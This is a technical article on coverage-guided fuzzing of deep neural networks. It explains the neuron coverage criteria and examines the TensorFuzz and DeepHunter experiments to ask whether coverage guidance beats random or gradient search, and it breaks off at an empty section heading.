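# Coverage-guided fuzzing of deep neural networks, and whether guidance beats random search

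## How a fuzzer tests a neural network

Coverage-guided fuzzing is an automated method of testing software. A fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random, runs the software on each changed copy and watches for failures. If a copy makes the software do something internally that no earlier input did, the fuzzer keeps it for further changes. It discards the other copies. The method was first used on ordinary programs such as file parsers and image viewers, where it has found hundreds of serious bugs. Since 2018, researchers have also applied it to deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than rules written by a programmer. They disagree about whether keeping inputs that trigger new internal behaviour is worthwhile for these networks.

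### Why coverage helps with ordinary programs

Fuzzing began without coverage guidance. In 1988 Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin had his students try to crash UNIX utilities by feeding them random input, and between 25 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed. But random input tends to fail a program's first check, so it rarely reaches the code behind that check.

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, give a small program that shows why random guessing can be slow and how recording coverage helps. The program reads four characters and crashes if they are "bad!". A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes anew each time has a one in 256⁴ chance of causing the crash, so it needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. But the program checks the second character only if the first is "b", the third only if the second is "a", and so on. A fuzzer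 that records which branches have run can therefore tell "bill" from "hill", even though the program prints nothing in either case. It keeps "bill" as a seed (an input to mutate further) and changes it until it finds an input starting with "ba", which becomes the next seed.

If every mutation replaced the byte that matters next, each stage would take 256 tries on average and the whole search 4 × 256 = 1,024. A fuzzer cannot identify that byte in advance, so Böhme and colleagues have it pick one of the four at random, which takes 1,024 tries per stage and about 4,096 in all. This total holds only if the fuzzer wastes no tries on old seeds. In a variant where it spends a fixed 65,536 tries on each seed before moving on, the total is about 262,000, still some 16,000 times fewer than blind guessing.

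The best-known fuzzer of this type is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013. AFL inserts a few instructions at each branch point of a program to count the jumps from one block of code to the next. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a JPEG decoder and a text file containing only the word "hello". When AFL changed the first byte to 0xff, the decoder still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the file. AFL then changed the second byte to 0xd8, which completed a valid header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had built a valid JPEG, a blank grey image 3 pixels wide.

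The same post explains that this trick fails when a program compares a whole password in one operation. A guess with most of its characters right then runs the same code as a guess with none right, so the fuzzer has no reason to keep it. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes a case in which AFL generated about 311 million inputs in 12 hours and never got past a check that a 32-bit integer equals 42. One remedy is to split a multi-byte comparison into single-byte ones, which *ROSA* (2025) says lets fuzzers get through such checks much more efficiently. The search method stays the same, but each correct byte can now lead to new code, so the fuzzer can keep partly correct inputs and build on them.

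Coverage guidance therefore helps only when blind guessing has almost no chance of finding the failure, some intermediate inputs register as new, and mutating those inputs is more likely to reach the failure than mutating the original seed. The password program meets all three conditions by design. Most of the later argument depends on whether a neural network meets them too.

### What to measure inside a network

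A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. In code, this is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by an operation on every element. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, point out that the branches in such code depend mostly on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the values in them. The program will therefore usually run the same lines in the same order for two quite different photographs.

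*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code in most of the networks tested. On such a network, a fuzzer guided by code coverage would keep that input and never find another that increased coverage.

Their replacement treats neurons roughly as ordinary testing treats statements. Write $T$ for the set of test inputs, $N$ for the set of neurons and $\phi(x,n)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose activation has exceeded a threshold $t$, for example 0, on at least one input:

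$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\exists x\in T,\ \phi(x,n)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all $x$" in place of "there exists $x$". That must be a slip, since each added test could then only lower the coverage. The prose definition beside it matches the one above, and later work such as *Neuroevolutionary algorithms driven by neuron coverage metrics for semi-supervised classification* (2023) gives the correct formula. The single inputs that ran all of the code gave an NC below 10%, so a fuzzer has room to increase it.

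NC makes no distinction between a neuron that barely responds and one that responds very strongly. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore run the training data through the network first and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) cuts that interval into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1,\dots,S^n_k$ and counts the share of sections that some test input has landed in:

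$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S^n_i:\exists x\in T,\ \phi(x,n)\in S^n_i\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

Activations outside the interval are ones that the training data never produced, and Ma and colleagues call them corner cases. Let $U(T)$ be the set of neurons that some input in $T$ has pushed above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $L(T)$ the set that some input has pushed below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both ends, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper one:

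$$\mathrm{NBC}(T)=\frac{|U(T)|+|L(T)|}{2|N|},\qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T)=\frac{|U(T)|}{|N|}$$

Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) drops the intervals and looks at rank. With $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ for the $k$ most active neurons of layer $i$ on input $x$, in a network of $l$ layers, it is the share of neurons that have ever been among the top $k$ of their layer:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T}\bigcup_{1\le i\le l}\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

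All five still guide fuzzers. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), for instance, uses them to test models that control neurostimulation. Other criteria treat the activations of a whole layer as one vector. TensorFuzz, for example, measures how far a new vector is from its nearest stored neighbour.

The five criteria differ widely in how hard they are to satisfy. Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, through LeNet-4, a small classifier with 148 neurons. Coverage was 62.2% by TKNC with $k=1$, 39.7% by KMNC with 10,000 sections, 13.5% by SNAC and 9.1% by NBC. Adding 10,000 adversarial images, made by altering the originals to force mistakes, raised the figures to 66.2%, 52.3%, 27.7% and 16.2% with one of the attack methods. Ma and colleagues take the rise as a sign that higher coverage may improve the chance of detecting defects. The support is weaker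 than it looks, because the enlarged set is twice the size of the original and some of the rise may come from quantity alone. A fuzzer also depends on pushing neurons into unusual ranges being a good way to find images that fool the network, and this does not follow even if images built to fool it push its neurons into such ranges.

A coverage measure is also a poor guide if it fills up quickly or if almost every input counts as new. Odena and Goodfellow want a measure that is hard to exhaust and keeps rising as fuzzing continues. They object that NC is too easy to exhaust, citing an earlier result that 25 random MNIST images bring it close to 100%. Top-k neuron patterns, a measure that Ma and colleagues also define, has the opposite problem. It counts the distinct combinations of most active neurons across all layers. On each of the two large image classifiers they tried, 5,000 photographs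 produced 4,999 different patterns, so a fuzzer guided by this measure would keep nearly every input.

### The fuzzing loop and its oracle

Apart from the coverage measure, fuzzing a neural network requires few changes to ordinary fuzzing. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, adapted the AFL loop to image classifiers, and Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, still use a loop of this form as the baseline to improve on. One round goes as follows.

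1. Choose a seed from the corpus, the set of inputs that the fuzzer currently holds. The choice may be uniform, or it may favour recent additions or seeds that have already led to something.
2. Mutate the seed. For an image this can mean adding noise, changing the brightness or contrast, or shifting and rotating the picture slightly.
3. Run the network on the mutant and record its output and its activations.
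4. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides whether the output is a failure, and save any failures.
5. Compare the activations with those that earlier inputs produced.
6. Add the mutant to the corpus if it raised coverage, discard it if not, and start again until time runs out.

The tools differ in what they do with a mutant that fails. DeepHunter saves it to the list of failures and never mutates it again. In Zhang and Sui's baseline, a failing mutant joins the corpus whether or not it raised coverage. TensorFuzz checks for failure and new coverage separately, so a failing input becomes a seed only if its activations are also new. This choice affects the score because a fuzzer that keeps mutating a known failure will probably report many near copies of it.

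Fuzzers for ordinary programs have a simple oracle, because a crash is easy to detect. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign doesn't crash, but returns a confident wrong answer in the same format as a right one. Paying people to label every mutant would defeat the purpose of automation. Most work handles the lack of a simple oracle in one of two ways.

One is to use only mutations that should leave the correct label as it was. If a slightly darker photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, any change in the network's answer is a failure. Zhang and Sui put this formally. Each coordinate of the input has to stay within given bounds, and for every input $x$ within them the network must satisfy

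$$\min_{c\neq c^*}\big(f(x)_{c^*}-f(x)_c\big)>0$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is the class it gave to the unaltered image. The check needs no human in the loop, but it puts all the weight on the mutations. Xie and colleagues describe the bind: small changes rarely produce a failure, while large ones produce more failures that are likelier to be meaningless, since the picture may no longer show anything. A raw count of failures therefore depends partly on how far the experimenter let the mutants stray.

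The other common oracle is disagreement between models. Pei and colleagues took three networks for each task and looked for inputs on which one gave a different answer from the rest. They found a driving network that correctly steered left on one road image but turned right into the guard rail on a slightly darker version. Odena and Goodfellow compared a network with its quantized copy, which stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory. A disagreement oracle still works when the mutation has changed the right answer, since it compares the models only with each other. But it misses every mistake that the models share, and when they differ, it doesn't show which is wrong.

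### A network with three neurons

A toy example makes it easier to see how NC behaves as a guide. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons:

$$h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1.5)$$

With the threshold at 0, a short run might look like this.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | NC so far | Result |
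|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | starting seed |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | discard |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2/3 | keep |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | keep |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | discard |

After (0.9, 0.8), every neuron has been active at least once, so NC cannot rise any further. From then on the fuzzer discards every mutant, regardless of its effect on the network, and the search amounts to random mutation of three fixed seeds.

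The input in the last row, (0.8, 0.9), is the first on which $h_2$ and $h_3$ are active together. If the network fails only when both are large, this would be a useful input to mutate further, but a fuzzer guided by NC discards it. The example that Pei and colleagues use to motivate NC has the same problem. They imagine a classifier that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron both respond strongly. Once a fuzzer has seen a red car, which covers "red", and an ordinary face, which covers "nose", the clown adds nothing to NC.

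A finer criterion takes longer to saturate. If each neuron ranged from 0 to 0.5 on the training data, KMNC with two sections per neuron splits each range at 0.25. The three seeds all fall in the lower sections, so KMNC starts at 3/6, and a new input (1.0, 0.9), with $h_3=0.4$, raises it to 4/6. But KMNC still scores each neuron separately, and the fuzzer still discards (0.8, 0.9).

Guidance also has little room to improve on blind search here. If a blind search draws points uniformly from the unit square, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each active half of the time and $h_3$ one time in eight. The search therefore reaches full NC after eight or nine draws on average, compared with 4.3 billion for the password. Real networks have thousands of neurons or more and their inputs have thousands of pixels, so the toy example proves nothing about them. It does suggest checking whether the activations that a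 criterion counts as new are hard to reach by chance, and whether reaching them brings the search closer to a failure.

### The rivals

Random search, one of the two main competitors to coverage guidance, applies the same mutations with no coverage feedback. In some studies it always mutates the original seeds, and in others it may also mutate its own mutants, which can matter a great deal. With one-byte mutations, a search that always returns to the seed "bill" can never produce "bad!", since three characters have to change. A search that mutates its mutants can get there, but it is far more likely to lose a correct character than to gain one, and it does no better than blind guessing. Random search is faster, though, because it doesn't record or compare activations. Böhme and colleagues make the general point for ordinary programs that even the most effective technique loses to blind fuzzing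 if each test takes too long to produce.

Gradient-based generation works because a neural network, unlike an ordinary program, is a differentiable function. A tester can calculate which small change to the input would most increase a chosen quantity, usually the loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and then make that change. The loss gives a direction at almost every point, so the tester doesn't need coverage to find intermediate inputs to build on. This method requires access to the network's weights and a backward pass for each gradient, whereas a random mutation needs only the forward pass. The approaches can be combined. DeepXplore follows gradients to activate inactive neurons, and Zhang and Sui's loop can use the gradient of the loss as one of its mutations while still using coverage to select which inputs to keep.

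*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on the subject. It describes the field as resting on the assumption that greater coverage makes errors more likely to be found, yet lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing among the open problems. Finding many failures is not enough to show that coverage guidance helps, because random search and gradient methods also find many. Pei and colleagues also warned at the outset that a search for differing outputs alone might simply find different manifestations of one root cause. Coverage guidance therefore needs to be compared with its rivals on the same budget, to see whether it finds more failures or, if not, different ones.

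## TensorFuzz and the search for rare errors

Some neural network failures are so rare that even a test set of 10,000 examples contains none. Odena and Goodfellow built TensorFuzz to find such failures, and as far as they knew, nobody had used coverage-guided fuzzing on neural networks before. In each of three experiments, TensorFuzz found failures that random search missed.

The TensorFuzz paper begins with the gaps that other methods leave. Formal verification can in principle cover every input in a region, but Reluplex, the verifier the paper discusses, is too slow for networks of practical size. Reluplex also analyses an idealised network whose matrix multiplications are exactly linear, whereas a real computer rounds its results. To find errors caused by rounding, a tester has to run the actual software on many inputs. Coverage is meant to guide the search when such errors are rare.

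### When an activation vector counts as new

Odena and Goodfellow want a coverage measure that is hard to exhaust, quick to compute, and usable on any architecture without special engineering. They reject the existing criteria partly because they don't meet the last requirement. NC was designed for ReLU networks, and a family of criteria based on pairs of neurons in adjacent layers has no obvious extension to networks with skip connections.

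The simplest general measure would record the whole activation vector and count any vector not seen before as new coverage. Nearly every input would then qualify. TensorFuzz therefore asks how far the vector is from those it has already stored. With $a(x)$ for the activation vector of input $x$ and $A$ for the set of stored vectors, it keeps $x$ if

$$\min_{a'\in A}\lVert a(x)-a'\rVert_2>L$$

where $L$ is a distance that the user sets. An exact search for the nearest neighbour gets slower as the corpus grows, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate one from an open-source library called FLANN.

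This rule can detect combinations of activations that NC misses. In the three-neuron example above, NC discarded the input (0.8, 0.9), the first to activate $h_2$ and $h_3$ together. Its activation vector is (0, 0.1, 0.2), and the nearest of the three stored vectors, (0.1, 0, 0.2), is about 0.14 away. With $L=0.1$, the distance rule gives the same results as NC on all the earlier inputs but keeps this one.

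The measure is also hard to exhaust in principle. Within a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, at most $(1+2R/L)^d$ vectors can all lie more than $L$ apart. If $R$ is ten times $L$, the limit is 21 vectors in one dimension and about 17 trillion in ten. A trained network will reach only part of that space, but the fuzzer is unlikely to run out of new vectors. Most of them may be unrelated to any failure, though. Odena and Goodfellow also want new coverage to bring incremental progress, which distance alone doesn't guarantee.

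Choosing which activations to store takes trial and error. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the logits alone, or from the layer before them. The logits are the scores, one per class, that the network turns into probabilities. Odena and Goodfellow don't explain why so few numbers are enough, but it is probably because the logits alone determine the network's answer, however much the earlier activations differ. An MNIST classifier has only ten logits, so the neighbour search also takes little computation.

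### Seeds and mutations

TensorFuzz favours recent seeds. If seed $c_k$ joined the corpus at time $t_k$, the probability of choosing it at time $t$ is

$$p(c_k,t)=\frac{e^{t_k-t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j-t}}$$

The current time cancels out, so only the gaps between arrival times matter. If seeds arrive one time unit apart, the newest is chosen about 63% of the time, the one before it 23% and the next 9%. If they arrive ten units apart, the newest is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as the one before it, so in effect each new seed descends from the one before it. Odena and Goodfellow found that uniform choice worked acceptably but this rule was faster. Xie and colleagues later found that choosing seeds for diversity matters more than choosing them for recency, in both raising coverage and detecting defects.

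TensorFuzz mutates images by adding white noise with a variance that the user sets. The noise accumulates over generations, so after 100 successive mutations its standard deviation at each pixel is about ten times that of a single step, which can make a digit unrecognizable. A second version of the mutation therefore limits how far each pixel may move from its value in the original image, not just in the latest seed, so that the mutant plausibly still belongs to its original class. Both versions clip the pixels to the range of the training data. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, adds or replaces one character at a random position.

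### An error planted in the loss

The first experiment looked for not-a-number values (NaNs), which a computer returns for undefined operations such as zero times infinity. A NaN usually spreads through every later calculation that uses it. Odena and Goodfellow trained a fully connected MNIST classifier to 98% validation accuracy with a loss function they had deliberately written in an unsafe way. No image in MNIST caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz found a NaN in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

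The gap between ten successes and none is too wide to be luck, and the arithmetic of such losses suggests why guidance could help. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, takes the logarithm of each class's probability. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-class example from a real program. With the paper's weights and input, the logits are 100.9 and −100.9, so the second class should have a probability of about $10^{-88}$. A 32-bit floating-point number can't hold a positive value that small, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

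To trigger an error like this, a search has to push two logits about 100 apart. Suppose they start 20 apart and a lucky mutation adds 4. A search that always returns to the original image would need a single mutation that adds 80, but a fuzzer keeping every mutation that widens the gap can get there in 20 such steps. Each step also moves the logit vector, so it counts as new coverage if $L$ is small enough. The "bad!" program has the same structure. A random search allowed to mutate its own mutants could also accumulate small steps, so the result still depends on what the baseline could do.

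The experiment is weaker evidence about errors in practice. Odena and Goodfellow planted the defect themselves. A deployed classifier also does not normally need to compute its loss, so such an error is more likely to disrupt training than to produce a dangerous answer.

### Whether a gradient can aim at a NaN

Odena and Goodfellow argue that a gradient-based search would not find such errors faster than random mutation, because it would have nothing to optimize: there is no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary output is to being a NaN.

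That is true of the output, but the search can aim at an earlier point in the calculation. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation*, look for the operation that could fail and measure how far its operand is from an invalid value. A logarithm needs an operand above 0, for example, and a 32-bit exponential overflows at about 88. If an operation is valid only when its operand $v(x)$ exceeds $c$, their tool GRIST defines a "suspect loss" and changes the input in small steps to reduce it:

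$$f(x)=v(x)-c,\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(x_t-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\big)$$

For the unsafe cross-entropy, $v(x)$ would be the probability inside the logarithm and $c$ would be zero. Coverage can help here because a search can approach the failure gradually. That also makes gradient-based search possible, which has the advantage that the gradient points towards the failure.

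GRIST triggered 78 of 79 numerical bugs in 63 real programs within 30 minutes each, and the last one when given an hour. Running the programs on their default inputs never triggered 34 of the bugs in ten attempts. The figure of 78 overstates GRIST's performance, though, because Yan and colleagues included 56 of the bugs on the grounds that GRIST or a rival tool had already found them. GRIST triggered 22 of the 23 bugs known beforehand, which is still a strong result.

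Li and colleagues improved on GRIST by also starting the gradient search from random points. On the same 79 bugs, with ten runs each, their tool RANUM succeeded in all 790 runs and GRIST in 766. Random sampling without gradients succeeded in 760. So a search that sampled widely enough could find most of these bugs without guidance, which means they were not rare in the sense that matters for TensorFuzz.

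However, these searches had more freedom than TensorFuzz. GRIST changes the training data and random starting values while a program trains, and RANUM chooses the network's weights along with its input, whereas TensorFuzz must work with a network that is already trained. When Li and colleagues required the weights to come from training on an example that the search also had to find, RANUM's success rate fell to 93% and random search's to 82%. Four of the six bugs on which RANUM sometimes failed involved operations that give little or no gradient. Neither team ran TensorFuzz on these bugs, so its performance against a gradient search on a fixed network remains unmeasured. *Beyond NaN* (2022) describes an attack that does keep the weights fixed. An attacker who knows the weights crafts an input that makes a network with a built-in optimization solver produce NaNs, which shows that a deliberate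 search can reach such errors in a trained model too.

Many numerical bugs can also be located without searching for inputs. *Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (2020) introduced DEBAR, a tool that works out the range of values each operation could receive and flags any range that includes an invalid value. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, it took two seconds per program on average, but it missed 31 of the 79 bugs and raised 12 false alarms. RANUM, which extends the method to more kinds of program, flagged all 79. Unlike an input found by a fuzzer, a flag doesn't prove that a valid image can trigger the error in a particular trained network. Even so, any case for using coverage guidance to find NaNs has to compare it with these methods as well as with random search.

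### Rounding errors and forbidden words

In the second experiment, Odena and Goodfellow compared an MNIST classifier that uses 32-bit numbers with a copy that uses 16-bit weights and activations. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then mutated test images, keeping each pixel within 0.4 of its original value, and found a disagreement for 70% of the images tried. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of mutations.

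If pixels run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.4 allows heavy noise but can't make a pure black pixel as bright as a pure white one. The digits should mostly stay readable, as Odena and Goodfellow intended. Their claim that these errors could have occurred in use is harder to assess. If the copy differs from the original only by small rounding errors, the two can disagree only where the top two classes are nearly tied. Zero disagreements in 10,000 images suggests a rate below about 3 in 10,000 on ordinary digits. The experiment shows that guidance can reach rare cases near many ordinary images. But here a gradient method could directly minimize the gap between the top two logits, so the argument about NaNs gives no reason to prefer coverage.

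The third experiment tested a small language model trained on Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The fuzzer changed the opening text given to the model and looked for continuations that repeated a word too often or contained one of ten forbidden words. Gradients are harder to use here because the opening changes by whole characters rather than by small amounts, and because the model draws each output character randomly. Odena and Goodfellow reset the random seed before every sample so that the same opening always produced the same continuation. They measured coverage using the model's hidden state, the vector that carries information forward, just after the model had read the opening.

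In 24 hours TensorFuzz produced six of the ten forbidden words and random search produced one. Both produced repeated words, so guidance made no visible difference to the easier target. This comparison is the most useful of the three in one respect, because both methods had the same amount of time, which for TensorFuzz included its neighbour searches. But each method ran only once, so it would take repeated runs to tell whether the gap reflects a real advantage or a lucky early seed.

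### The 2019 version and the released code

Catherine Olsson and David Andersen coauthored the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019 with Odena and Goodfellow. That version combines coverage guidance with property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that a function should always have and the system generates inputs to check it. This makes the oracle more general, since the fuzzer can search for violations of any property a programmer can write as code.

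The new version also applies the tool to broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories and to performance improvements in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The loss function tests partly address the complaint that the original NaN was planted, because other people wrote the faulty code. But finding real bugs doesn't show that coverage guidance was responsible. Li and colleagues' random sampling also did well on real numerical bugs, though with the weights free to vary.

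The released code did not develop into a maintained tool. In its README, Odena and Goodfellow say that it is still a prototype and that they ultimately want people to use it to test real software. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the repository opened on 6 September 2018 and received its last update 19 days later, well before the conference. Its owners have since archived it.

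Researchers still use TensorFuzz as a reference point for other fuzzers. In 2019, Xie and colleagues compared it with DeepHunter and reported that DeepHunter found four times as many quantization defects on MobileNet, an image classifier designed for phones. In 2026, Zhang and Sui treat TensorFuzz as one of the standard designs but criticise its speed, because it runs the network on a batch of inputs at once but its mutation and coverage steps don't make the same use of parallel hardware.

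## DeepHunter and the search for misclassified images

DeepHunter, the fuzzer that Xie and colleagues adapted from AFL in 2018, searches for images that a classifier gets wrong. Such failures are usually far more common than the NaN that Odena and Goodfellow planted. Blurring or tilting a picture slightly is often enough to change a network's answer, so an unguided search will find many of them. Coverage guidance therefore has to improve on a search that already succeeds.

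Two conference papers on the tool followed in 2019. The July paper covers the larger experiments. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a short tool paper by Xie, Chen and colleagues, has the clearest comparison of guided with unguided search.

### How the tool runs

The user supplies a trained network and some starting images that the network classifies correctly. DeepHunter records the range of each neuron's output on the training data and then runs the loop described in the first section. A mutant fails if the network classifies it differently from its seed, and DeepHunter checks coverage only for mutants that pass.

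The first version of DeepHunter, from 2018, keeps its tests in batches and uses feedback from the run to decide which ones to mutate next. Batching saves time because a graphics processor can run many images through a network together in little more time than it takes to run one. This matters for the larger classifiers that Xie and colleagues wanted to test.

DeepHunter tracks coverage with an array of zeros and ones. For NC, the array has one entry per neuron, or 148 entries for the digit classifier LeNet-4. For KMNC, it has one entry per section of each neuron's range, which makes 148,000 if each range has 1,000 sections. A mutant counts as new if it fills any entry that was still zero. There are far more entries to fill under KMNC than under NC, so a corpus guided by KMNC will tend to grow faster.

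DeepHunter lets the user change the coverage criterion without changing anything else. It offers NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC, but not TensorFuzz's distance measure. An experimenter can therefore compare the five criteria using the same mutations and starting images.

DeepHunter never returns failed tests to the corpus, so every seed in it is an image that the network still classifies correctly. But a seed that is very close to being misclassified stays in the corpus, and DeepHunter can return to it repeatedly and collect many errors from nearly the same picture. Xie and colleagues suggest rerunning the passing tests after developers update the model, to check whether it now fails on inputs it used to handle.

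### Mutations that should keep the label

TensorFuzz alters images with white noise, while DeepHunter uses eight transformations to imitate more of the ways photographs vary. Four change pixel values by adjusting contrast or brightness, or by adding blur or noise. The other four (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation) are affine, which means they move the image's points but keep straight lines straight.

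A lineage may include any number of pixel-value changes but only one affine change. Xie and colleagues adopted this rule because, in their experience, repeated affine changes tend to produce invalid images. For example, six rotations of 30 degrees turn a 6 into a 9, although each rotation looks harmless on its own, and a few translations in the same direction can push a digit out of the frame.

Repeated pixel-value changes can also ruin a picture, so DeepHunter limits their total effect. Let $L_0(s,s')$ be the number of pixel values that differ between a reference image $s$ and a mutant $s'$, and let $L_\infty(s,s')$ be the largest change to any one of them, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. DeepHunter accepts the mutant if

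$$\begin{cases}L_\infty(s,s')\le 255 & \text{when } L_0(s,s')<\alpha\cdot\mathrm{size}(s)\\[2pt] L_\infty(s,s')<\beta\cdot 255 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathrm{size}(s)$ is the number of pixel values in the image. The first line sets no real limit, since no value can change by more than 255. A mutant may therefore alter a few pixels completely or many pixels slightly.

With $\alpha=0.02$ and $\beta=0.2$, DeepHunter can change up to 15 pixels of a 28-by-28 MNIST digit by any amount. If it changes more than 15, each must stay within 50 of its original value. This limit is about half of what TensorFuzz allowed when it compared the 32-bit and 16-bit classifiers. If DeepHunter brightens a grey picture by 10% at a time, a pixel that starts at 100 reaches 146 after four steps and 161 after five, so the fifth step breaks the limit.

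DeepHunter's test compares each mutant with the original image, not the latest seed, as in the bounded version of TensorFuzz's noise. A rotated digit differs from the original at many pixels and by large amounts even when it is still readable, so the test would reject almost every rotation. After an affine change such as a rotation, DeepHunter therefore applies the same change to the original and compares later mutants with the result.

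None of this guarantees that the original label is still correct. Fifteen pixels are enough to add a short bar across the top of a 1, making it look like a 7, though random noise will hardly ever put them there. In the July paper, Xie and colleagues report that up to 98% of the new tests were valid, which means they preserved the meaning of the original image.

### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer with hundreds of seeds has to choose which to mutate, and fuzzers commonly favour recent ones. The reasoning comes from ordinary programs, where mutants of an input that has just reached new code are likely to reach the neighbouring branches. TensorFuzz favours recent seeds for this or a similar reason, as does DeepTest, a 2018 tool by Tian, Pei and colleagues that mutates road images, guided by NC, to test driving networks.

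DeepHunter's own rule looks at how often it has already used a seed. If it has mutated seed $s$ in $f(s)$ earlier rounds, the selection probability is

$$P(s)=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{f(s)}{\gamma} & \text{if } f(s)<(1-p_{\min})\,\gamma\\[6pt] p_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly a seed loses priority, and $p_{\min}$ is a floor that ensures old seeds can still be chosen. With $\gamma=10$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, a seed's value starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after its fifth round, and stays at 0.1 from its ninth round on. These values don't sum to 1 across the corpus, so they are best read as relative priorities. Xie and colleagues call this rule frequency-aware, and they also include a uniform rule that gives every seed the same chance.

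### Guided and unguided search on LeNet-4

For the tool paper, Xie and colleagues took 500 MNIST test images that LeNet-4 classified correctly and ran DeepHunter for 2,000 iterations in each of several configurations. They first varied the coverage criterion while keeping the frequency-aware seed rule, then varied the seed rule while keeping neuron coverage (NC) as the criterion. The random runs used the same tool with coverage guidance switched off.

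| Coverage criterion | Seed rule | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| NC | frequency-aware | 2,096 |
| TKNC | frequency-aware | 2,032 |
| SNAC | frequency-aware | 1,858 |
| NBC | frequency-aware | 1,743 |
| KMNC | frequency-aware | 1,124 |
| NC | uniform | 2,030 |
| NC | TensorFuzz's | 680 |
| NC | DeepTest's | 677 |
| none | random | 390 |

Every guided configuration found more errors than random testing, and the best found over five times as many. Xie and colleagues conclude that coverage guidance is generally more effective than random testing and that NC tends to detect the most errors.

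DeepHunter reports one total per configuration, with no repeated runs and no significance test. A run lasted around eight minutes, at about 0.24 seconds per iteration, so ten repeats of everything in the table would have taken half a day on one machine. Without repeats, the small differences mean little. Even if every error were independent, chance alone would typically make two totals of about 2,000 differ by some 64, which is the size of the gap between NC and TKNC and nearly the size of the gap between the frequency-aware and uniform rules. Errors that descend from the same seed are not independent, so the real variation is probably larger. The gap between 2,096 and 390 is much too wide to come from this sort of noise.

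The difference could still have causes other than coverage. For example, the tool paper doesn't say whether random testing could mutate images it had already mutated, and it compares runs with the same number of iterations rather than the same running time.

*Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, on the tool's companion site, shows a handwritten 3 that went through 14 intermediate images, all of which the network classified correctly, before a further mutation produced an error. By then the digit had a ring of dots around it, roughly in the shape of a rectangle or a zero. The site presents this as an advantage of coverage guidance and argues that simple random mutation would have great difficulty producing such a test. That is surely right for a search that starts every mutation from the original image, but this one example doesn't show whether a search that mutates its own mutants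 would also need coverage guidance.

The count also depends on how many of the errors are valid. Even with an overall validity of 98%, invalid images may make up a larger share of the errors than of the mutants, because they are more likely than valid ones to change the network's answer. Suppose each iteration makes 20 mutants, or 40,000 in a run. If 2% are invalid and the network misclassified all 800 of them, they would account for 38% of the 2,096 errors. The true share could be far lower, but finding it would require checking the failed tests.

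The order of the criteria is also surprising. KMNC takes longer to saturate than NC, yet on LeNet-4 it found the fewest errors of the five criteria and NC found the most. A likely reason is that KMNC counts too many mutants as new. If most mutants enter the corpus, the fuzzer spreads its 2,000 iterations over thousands of seeds, many of which differ from their parents only in details unrelated to misclassification. NC admits fewer seeds, so each gets more iterations. The corpus size under each criterion would test this explanation, but the tool paper doesn't report it.

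### Seed choice against coverage

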